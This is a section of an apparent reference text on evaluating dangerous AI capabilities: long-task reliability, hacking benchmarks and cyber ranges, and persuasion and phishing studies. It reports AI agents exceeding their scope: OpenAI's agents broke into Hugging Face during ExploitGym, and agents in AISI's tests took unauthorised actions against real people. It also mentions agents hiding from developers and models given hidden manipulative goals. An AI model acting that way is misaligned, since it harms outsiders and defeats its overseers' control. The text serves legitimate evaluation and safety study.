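A model can handle longer tasks without becoming a better planner. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, the model succeeds at each with probability $p$, and one error ruins the whole task. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is $p^n$. The longest task that the model completes half the time then has

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

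steps. At 99 per cent reliability this is 69 steps, and at 99.9 per cent it is 693. On a test of single steps, the two models would look almost the same, yet one could complete tasks ten times as long.

The same gain can come from correcting errors. An agent that makes an error in 1 per cent of steps but notices and fixes nine in ten of them can complete tasks about as long as an agent that is right 99.9 per cent of the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge that single steps require. Much of the growth in time horizons could therefore come from reliability and error correction.

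The philosopher Toby Ord explored a version of this idea in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human task time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The success rate on a task of length $t$ is

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

where $h$ is again the 50 per cent horizon. Setting $P$ to 0.8 gives an 80 per cent horizon of $0.32h$, whatever the model. The appeal of this rule is that a forecaster who knows one horizon could calculate all the others.

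A constant failure rate fits Claude Opus 4.5 badly. The model's 50 per cent horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original tasks implies an 80 per cent horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27. METR took both figures from a logistic curve, so this compares two fitted curves, but the difference is large. On OpenAI's research tasks, success also fell more slowly with task length than the rule predicts. Under a constant failure rate, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours would imply about 21 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours, but OpenAI reported 35 per cent.

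In both cases, success falls more slowly with task length than Ord's model predicts, and there are more failures on short tasks. One explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been a coin toss, only about 3 per cent of tasks would have had the same result in all six runs. GPT-5 evidently lacked something that certain tasks required, and those tasks can't be identified by how long they take people.

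This matters when a forecaster needs a level of reliability that nobody has measured. For Claude Opus 4.5, Ord's model implies a 99 per cent horizon of about four minutes, while extending METR's logistic curve gives about seven seconds. METR does not report 99 per cent horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them. The reliability an AI system needs depends on the threat. An attacker who can easily try again may be content with a system that usually fails, whereas an agent hiding from its developer might have to go weeks without a mistake.

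### Tests that isolate planning or endurance

Researchers can test a model's endurance separately from its planning by giving it the plan. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) supplied models with a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn the model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure came from carrying out the steps.

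Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when smaller ones had perfect accuracy on the first turn. Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, contrary to the assumption of a constant $p$. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted errors into the record of earlier turns, and models then made more mistakes of their own. Larger models had this problem too, but models trained to reason at length before answering largely avoided it. GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn, and Claude Sonnet 4, the next best, could carry out 432.

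Sinha and colleagues' result is compatible with the poor fit of Ord's model. Errors can make further errors more likely within a task even when the overall success rate across many tasks falls slowly because the tasks differ in difficulty. Since the models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment differed mainly after many steps, a forecast based on a short test of a small model may miss most of what scale adds.

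Classical planning tests isolate the ability to plan. In PlanBench, which Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model receives a starting arrangement, a goal and a list of permitted actions, and must write a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The best-known problems involve stacking blocks. A program checks whether the plan works, and the model does not have to carry it out.

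Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) that the best ordinary language model solved 62.6 per cent of the block problems, while OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, solved 97.8 per cent. When they replaced the names of the actions and objects with misleading ones, leaving the logic unchanged, the ordinary models solved at most about 5 per cent and o1-preview solved 52.8 per cent. On larger block problems with the usual names, whose shortest solutions took 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview solved about 24 per cent, while a conventional planning program solved all of them.

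The drop after renaming suggests that the models relied partly on familiar wording, but it has since become smaller. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a strong conventional planner, though it still did worse when they disguised the names. Claims from 2023 and 2024 that language models cannot plan are out of date for problems of this kind. But these problems have fixed rules and complete information, and nothing changes unless the planner acts.

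Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs introduced in 2025, requires planning and sustained work over a long period. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. It has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices, collect cash and pay a daily fee. Each of these jobs is easy, but a run can use more than 20 million tokens. In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of about $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. The model's worst run ended below the starting $500. Agents misread delivery dates, forgot orders or fell into strange loops from which they rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection to when the model's memory filled up, so running out of space does not seem to explain them.

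Vending-Bench 2 simulates a full year and adds suppliers who overcharge or fail to deliver. When Andon Labs released it in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with an average final balance of about $5,478. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,017. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, nearly eight times as much. The benchmark does not measure how much of the shortfall comes from poor strategy and how much from poor execution.

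A low score on any of these tests could also mean that the model did not use all of its ability. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues tried to measure this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). In a simulated world of blocks, models had to gather information about the blocks' heights from noisy measurements, work out which blocks to combine, and build towers. Everitt and colleagues first measured each model's ability on the separate subtasks and calculated how well it could do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully. In simplified form, their measure is

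$$G = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{attainable}} - R_{\text{random}}},$$

where $R$ is the average result: the one the model achieved, the one that random actions would achieve, or the one its subtask abilities would allow. If random actions score 10, the model scores 25 and its abilities would allow 40, then $G$ is 0.5.

Most models scored below 1, so they were not using their full abilities towards the goal. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from its raw performance. The unused ability is a form of elicitation gap that encouragement alone does not seem to close, since prompts urging the models to try harder had only a moderate effect. Later training that makes models more goal-directed could raise their scores on long tasks even if their subtask abilities stay the same.

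### Plans over months and against opponents

None of these tests comes close to measuring long-horizon planning as Shevlane and colleagues defined it, with adversaries and unfamiliar settings. METR's tasks rarely involve an opponent, and Sinha and colleagues gave the model the plan. Vending-Bench 2 simulates a year, but its suppliers do not study the agent's strategy over months and change their own to defeat it. Andon Labs also runs an Arena version in which several agents compete at the same location and can start price wars. This is closer to a contest between planners, but selling snacks under fixed rules is much simpler than evading a security team that investigates each intrusion and rebuilds its defences.

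A realistic test would also take too long. Cotra notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5. At that pace, a six-month trial of one model would end after its successor had been released. Simulations can run faster than real time, but only if the designer can specify in advance how the world and the opponents respond.

Long plans also depend on judgement about which goals and methods are worth pursuing, and models' results here are less impressive than in coding. In METR's November 2026 update, METR's staff did not consider any of the AI evaluations that models designed useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check success quickly, and it is harder to apply to choices whose results become clear only months later. Planning of this kind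 may therefore improve more slowly than time horizons on software tasks. But METR also found exponential growth in several other fields, starting from different levels, so a low level today is weak evidence of slow growth. Forecasters do not yet have a series of scores to estimate a trend for plans that last months and face opponents who adapt.

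## Hacking

Threat-specific testing works better for hacking than for most other dangers, because evaluators can build a target that nobody uses, let a model attack it, and check automatically whether the attack worked. UK AISI develops its threat models with security bodies such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), then builds tasks to test the abilities each threat requires. A team at Google DeepMind has published a detailed account of how to do this.

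### From real attacks to test tasks

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and Google's data on past breaches. They picked seven kinds of attack that are common, do serious damage and seem likely to benefit from AI. These include phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get into a system, and zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw still unknown to the software's maker. They then divided attacks into the seven stages of the Cyberattack Chain, a standard model from the defence company Lockheed Martin.

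Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten security experts at Google about 13 major attacks since 2010, such as WannaCry and SolarWinds, to find out which stages cost attackers most. The experts estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google security specialist of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 per cent of an attack's total cost.

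| Stage | What the attacker does | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | 19.2% |
| Weaponisation | Prepares malicious software and other tools | 35.9% |
| Delivery | Gets the tools to the target | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to break in | 9.8% |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 3.2% |
| Command and control | Directs the hijacked machines from outside | 6.4% |
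| Actions on objectives | Steals data or causes damage | 17.6% |

The last figure depends heavily on SolarWinds, and falls to 11 per cent without it.

These shares indicate where help from AI would matter most. If stage $i$ makes up a share $s_i$ of the cost, and AI removes a fraction $r_i$ of that stage's cost, the whole attack becomes cheaper by

$$\text{saving} = \sum_i s_i r_i.$$

A model that halves the cost of weaponisation makes the average attack about 18 per cent cheaper, while one that makes installation free makes it only 3 per cent cheaper.

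However, the estimates apply to a skilled professional, and a beginner would face different bottlenecks. An attack can also fail at a stage that requires few resources, for example if defenders notice the intruder during installation.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, on 50 unpublished tasks that matched the bottlenecks. It solved 11, including half of the easy tasks but only one of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded at 40 per cent of tasks in operational security (avoiding detection and identification), 30 per cent in writing malware, 11 per cent in reconnaissance and 6 per cent in exploiting flaws. Operational security is mainly useful for installation and for command and control, which together make up less than a tenth of the average cost of an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough abilities.

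The model could enter only 30 commands per task, though, and it often got stuck trying small variations of a failed approach. The low score may therefore reflect the set-up as well as the model.

The team also found that evaluators had paid too little attention to evasion and to keeping access after a break-in. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) surveyed attack benchmarks and similarly found that benchmarks for the later stages of an attack were severely limited in coverage and quality.

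### Capture-the-flag tasks

Rodriguez and colleagues used capture-the-flag tasks, the most common kind of hacking test. The model tries to break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. Scoring is simple, since the model either finds the flag or doesn't. AISI's set contains 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They cover skills such as cryptography, attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code).

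Models have improved quickly at these tasks. Before April 2025 no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level tasks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time. In a later comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent. GPT-5.5's lead of about three points is little evidence that it is more capable, since AISI's two figures for Mythos Preview differ by more than four points. On OpenAI's own capture-the-flag test, its models' score rose from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent that November, according to the news aggregator Particle News. By September 2026 OpenAI had retired the test because its models were scoring too close to the maximum.

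A high score on capture-the-flag tasks shows that a model has particular skills, but a real attack requires dozens of steps across many machines. Most of these tasks also have no defender trying to catch the attacker. Some do test evasion, but they are still much smaller than an operation against a company.

### Tests on known flaws

A second kind of test uses known flaws in real software. ExploitBench, for example, contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the faulty code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, and must write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. In July 2026, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies used this benchmark to compare the open-weight model Kimi K3 with others (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

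ExploitBench awards credit for partial progress. For each flaw, a program checks for 16 achievements, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker wants. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{41}\sum_{v=1}^{41}\frac{c_v}{16},$$

where $c_v$ is the number of different achievements the model reaches for flaw $v$ over five attempts. If any attempt ends with the model running arbitrary code, $c_v$ is set to 16.

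Partial credit helps forecasters because the score can start rising before a model can complete an exploit. But counting the best of five attempts doesn't show how reliable the model is. If a model succeeds 37 per cent of the time on each flaw, and the attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once in five attempts about 90 per cent of the time. Best-of-five scoring may suit an attacker who can keep trying, but not one who has a single chance before the defenders respond.

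GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, even with the least reasoning OpenAI allowed. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because Astra's training data included old flaws. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra still succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, an advantage that memory can't explain. It also found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

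Another benchmark, ExploitGym, tests models on 869 known vulnerabilities and gives no credit for partial progress. The model must retrieve a flag from a remote target, and an AI judge checks that it used the intended vulnerability.

Tests on known flaws are closer to real hacking than most capture-the-flag tasks because the software is real. But they still give the model much of what an attacker would have to find out, such as the description of the flaw provided in both ExploitBench and ExploitGym. SEC-bench Pro also tests discovery, using 183 flaws in two browsers' JavaScript engines. OpenAI found that the public grading program could not trace flaws to their causes accurately enough, which artificially limited scores. Grading errors can therefore make a benchmark seem to level off while models continue to improve.

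### Whole simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model has to link many steps into one attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over a company's whole network, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. AISI gave recent models up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 and became the first model to finish all 32, which it did in three of its ten attempts.

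In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, a difference between three and six could easily be due to chance. But the later checkpoint also finished three of ten attempts on "Cooling Tower", an industrial equipment range that the earlier version had never completed. Developers therefore cannot assume that test results for one version apply to later ones.

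As on other long tasks, small improvements in reliability can greatly increase how often a model finishes. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a success rate of about 96.3 per cent per step to finish 30 per cent of attempts, and 98.4 per cent to finish 60 per cent. Real steps vary in difficulty, and a model can get stuck on one for an entire attempt. The average number of completed steps is therefore a useful second measure, especially for models that never finish.

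"The Last Ones" is easier than many real targets because the model starts with network access, faces no active defenders, and isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to tests. RAND also saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had left on a target. Evaluators therefore need to restore a range fully between runs, and companies need to clean up fully after a break-in.

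AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no route planned by its designers. It also had automated protection on its machines and tighter access controls. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that the two Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

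Some conditions favoured the models. A mistake in the set-up gave them more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though they still had no passwords. AISI had turned off an important Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. There was also no security team, human or AI, to respond to the attack. The NCSC warned against taking the result as proof that AI can break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

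The test conditions probably also held the models back. AISI thought that better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results, which it called "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Zero Energy took five months to build, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but its successor succeeded in every completed run, a jump that forecasters could not have predicted from GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate alone. Evaluators could look for partial progress, but that is harder to define on a range without a planned route, because there is no fixed list of steps to count.

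Some evidence suggests that these skills carry over to real systems. AISI asked several models to look for weaknesses in a real system with many users. For less than £150, one model found a five-step way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

### How fast hacking ability is growing

AISI also calculates 80 per cent time horizons for hacking from its narrow tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

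In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. A 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes in a year at the first rate and about 94 minutes at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. The February trend had looked stable, because leaving out any single earlier model would have put the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But that check only measures how much the estimate depends on each past model, so it could not rule out a change of pace.

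AISI could not say whether the two models marked a new trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate horizons. The limit keeps models comparable, but it means AISI's horizons underestimate what an attacker with more money could achieve.

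In July 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best model with public weights, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 on cyber ranges. This put it four to seven months behind the frontier, while open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind. Anyone with the weights can remove a model's refusals. If the gap stays this small, a developer that forecasts a new hacking ability in its own closed model should therefore expect attackers to get something similar from an open model within about a year.

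### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets High and Critical thresholds for models' hacking ability. High roughly covers models that could produce working zero-day exploits or help with stealthy intrusions into companies, according to Particle News. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026.

A model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, from start to finish, when given only a general goal. Critical requires much more independence than High, and success against stronger defences.

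On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. On 1 September, it announced that Astra had reached that level. The most direct evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. Astra could use up to 64 subagents (copies working on parts of the task).

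In the browser test, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this version lacked some of the usual protections and asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

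The security company Irregular also tested Astra, with more mixed results. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. In a set of short challenges, it succeeded at every simulated network attack but only 52 per cent of evasion tasks.

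OpenAI and Irregular can both be right, because they used different targets and may have meant different things by "hardened". The definition of Critical does not say how many systems count as "many", so OpenAI had to judge. Astra's success against a current browser and operating system is strong evidence that it can find and exploit unknown flaws without help. Irregular's results make it less clear how widely it can do this. Zero Energy later provided some evidence on the second condition, since AISI gave the models only a goal and they devised new techniques to reach it. However, there was no security team to stop them.

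The tests OpenAI had used to assess the High level were of little use for this decision because models had already reached the tests' ceiling. To forecast when a model will become Critical, a developer needs to run harder tests while models still fail most of them.

### When a test causes harm

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned targets during a test called ExploitGym and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test. Testing a dangerous ability can therefore cause the harm that the test was meant to warn about.

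The incident also revealed abilities outside the scored task. In the version of ExploitGym that OpenAI used for Astra, an exploit counts only if the model uses the intended flaw. This rule is reasonable for measuring skill at the assigned task, but a model could successfully attack the surrounding infrastructure and still score zero. To find out what a model can do, evaluators have to read the records of its runs as well as the scores.

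OpenAI later built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, adding tempting targets that the model was not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to access them in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. This result concerns Astra's propensity to break in rather than its capability. OpenAI also cautions that passing its tests does not establish that a model will behave reliably elsewhere. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the incident and Astra's abilities as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training, some of which OpenAI had paused.

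During one of AISI's own cyber evaluations, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. AISI had given them access because real attackers would have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered the design of its tests. AISI resumed most testing around the start of October.

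These precautions can make tests less realistic. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, so the models could not look up information or download tools as an attacker would. Evaluators can restore some realism by copying useful documents and software into the closed network, but they have to guess what a model will need. If they leave out something important, the model's score will be too low.

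## Persuasion, deception and manipulation of people

Many cyberattacks begin by tricking a person rather than exploiting a software flaw. AI that is good at influencing people could also help with scams and election interference, or persuade its auditors to make a wrong decision. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and reasons and leaves them free to judge. Manipulation bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. For example, a fundraiser who accurately describes what a donation buys is using rational persuasion, one who exploits the listener's guilt is manipulating, and one who makes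 up a famine is deceiving.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind also separate efficacy (whether people change their beliefs or behaviour) from propensity (how often a model uses manipulative techniques). Efficacy is closer to what this reference calls a capability.

### Why people are harder to test on than computers

Researchers measure persuasion by asking people for their opinions and comparing the answers with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. They can't use a program to check whether someone has changed their mind, as they can to check whether a model found the flag in a hacking test. The differences between groups are usually a few points on a 100-point scale, while people's opinions vary far more than that. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, comparing two groups of 100 people gives a margin of error of about 7 points either way. With 2,500 people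 per group, the margin falls to about 1.4 points.

Ethics also limits the tests, since researchers cannot cheat people out of their savings to see whether a model could. Akbulut and colleagues therefore used small sums and invented products, and explained the deception to participants afterwards. Time is another obstacle, because a typical test lasts about ten minutes, while a scammer or political campaign may work on the same person for months.

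### Changing opinions in conversation

Most researchers measure stated attitudes. In the largest such study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models that had instructions to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is

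$$E = \bar{Y}_{\text{persuasion}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}},$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is a group's average rating at the end, and the control group had no persuasive conversation.

The average effect was 9.4 points. Conversations with two OpenAI models moved people 41 and 52 per cent more than 200-word messages by the same models. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight persuasion strategies. Telling a model to give facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for only telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from psychology, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than that basic prompt. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

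Some of the evidence was false. The share of GPT-4o's claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent when the prompt asked for information. But false claims did not seem to aid persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A high score on this kind of test therefore does not show that a model is good at deception, since most of the effect may come from ordinary argument.

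*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The best performers could win £1,000.

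| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from a single experiment, while its other leads come from pooled data. The coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but the coaching did not significantly improve their results. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded the average for AI.

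The AI's main advantage appears to be the amount it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95 per cent interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants were poor at noticing which claims were false.

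These results apply to text conversations between strangers. A salesperson talking face to face, or a trusted friend, might do better than the debaters did.

### Money, petitions and hidden requests

People may say they agree with something and still not act on it. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some participants first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, about three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. However, it is much easier to give away part of a small, unexpected bonus than a large sum one has earned.

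Akbulut and colleagues tested behaviour more broadly, in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investments and health supplements. One group talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. A second group talked to a model with the same kind of goal, but with instructions not to deceive and no mention of those techniques. The control group read cards that argued for one side. Participants could then sign a petition, consult an adviser or give up some of their bonus for a cause, an investment or a trial of a supplement.

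The results differed by topic:

- On investments, both versions of the model changed more beliefs than the cards did and led more people to stake money.
- On public policy, both changed more beliefs and got more people to agree to sign a petition, but neither significantly affected donations.
- On health, the model with manipulative instructions reversed more people's opinions than the cards did, but neither version significantly affected behaviour.

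Some of this variation may come from the cards, which were unusually persuasive on health. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. A developer who tests persuasion on one topic in one country therefore can't assume the score applies to other topics or countries.

Other tests measure whether people comply with a hidden request. In an early example from 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a model chat with people while secretly trying to get them to click on a suspicious link or run code. These chats resemble an attack more than a political discussion does, and a computer can record whether the person complied.

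### Phishing

Simulated phishing also gives a clear result, since the target either clicks on the link or does not. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), the click rate was 12 per cent for ordinary scam emails from online databases, 54 per cent for emails by human experts, 54 per cent for emails an AI system wrote without help, and 56 per cent for AI emails with human assistance. The AI system also researched its targets and found accurate and useful information in 88 per cent of cases, so an attacker could automate the research as well as the writing.

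A year earlier, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) had found click rates of 30 to 44 per cent for emails written by GPT-4 and 69 to 79 per cent for emails written with an expert method. Together, the two studies suggest that AI caught up with experts within about a year. But the click rates for experts' emails and ordinary scam emails were both much lower in the later study. The participants or the emails must have differed, so the change in AI's click rate does not reflect only progress in AI.

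A click is also only one step in an attack, and its importance depends on how many people the attacker can try. If each recipient clicks with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ recipients clicks is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If a phishing email is sent to five people, the chance that at least one clicks is 47 per cent at a 12 per cent click rate and 98 per cent at a 54 per cent click rate. With 20 recipients, even the lower click rate gives a 92 per cent chance. Better phishing emails therefore help most when the attacker targets a few well-chosen people, or when a few reports of suspicious emails would alert the defenders.

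### Testing whether a model tries to manipulate

Akbulut and colleagues describe several tests that need no human participants because they score only the model's behaviour. MACHIAVELLI scores models on deception, manipulation and power-seeking, PersuSafety checks whether they refuse unethical persuasion tasks, and OpenDeception simulates conversations between AI agents to see whether one deceives another. These tests are cheap enough to repeat on many models, including small experimental ones. However, a model standing in for the target may react differently from a person. In Akbulut and colleagues' own work, Gemini used manipulative techniques more often with simulated participants than with real ones.

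How often a model tries to manipulate people is also a poor guide to how well it succeeds. Another AI model checked Gemini's replies in the policy studies for eight manipulative techniques, such as false promises and appeals to fear. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent when it had only a goal. In these studies, the two versions still changed people's beliefs and behaviour about equally. Conversations in which Gemini appealed to guilt or fear were less likely to change people's minds, while those in which it disparaged other groups were more likely to. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt when it was already failing to persuade.

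A developer therefore needs both to count a model's attempts at manipulation and to test their effect on people. Counting can show that a model manipulates people when nobody asked it to, but only tests on people can show whether the attempts work.

### Targeted and sustained manipulation

An attacker might choose one official or engineer, study them, invent a trustworthy identity and return until they give in. Threat models for manipulation rarely involve a ten-minute chat with a random stranger. The average change in attitude is a poor guide to how well such an attack would work, because it hides how much people differ and the attacker can pick those who are easiest to influence. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various human persuaders.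 But these people risked nothing by changing their opinion, whereas an engineer who hands over a password risks their job.

Repeated conversations could matter more than how persuasive any single one is. *Artificial Influence* (2023) pointed out that AI does not tire and can check in with someone as often as is useful. The effect of a single conversation fades. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, AI's effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable by then. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations.

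To see what repetition might do, suppose each monthly conversation adds $a$ points and a fraction $r$ of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. The effect then approaches

$$E_{\infty} = \frac{a}{1-r}.$$

If $a$ is 10 and $r$ is 0.4, this is about 17 points. Later conversations might add less as people hear the same arguments again, or more if they come to trust the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research, so there is little basis for choosing realistic values.

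The event closest to what the threat models describe happened by accident, in the AISI cyber evaluation mentioned in the section on hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in July 2026, in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks with access to the real internet. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

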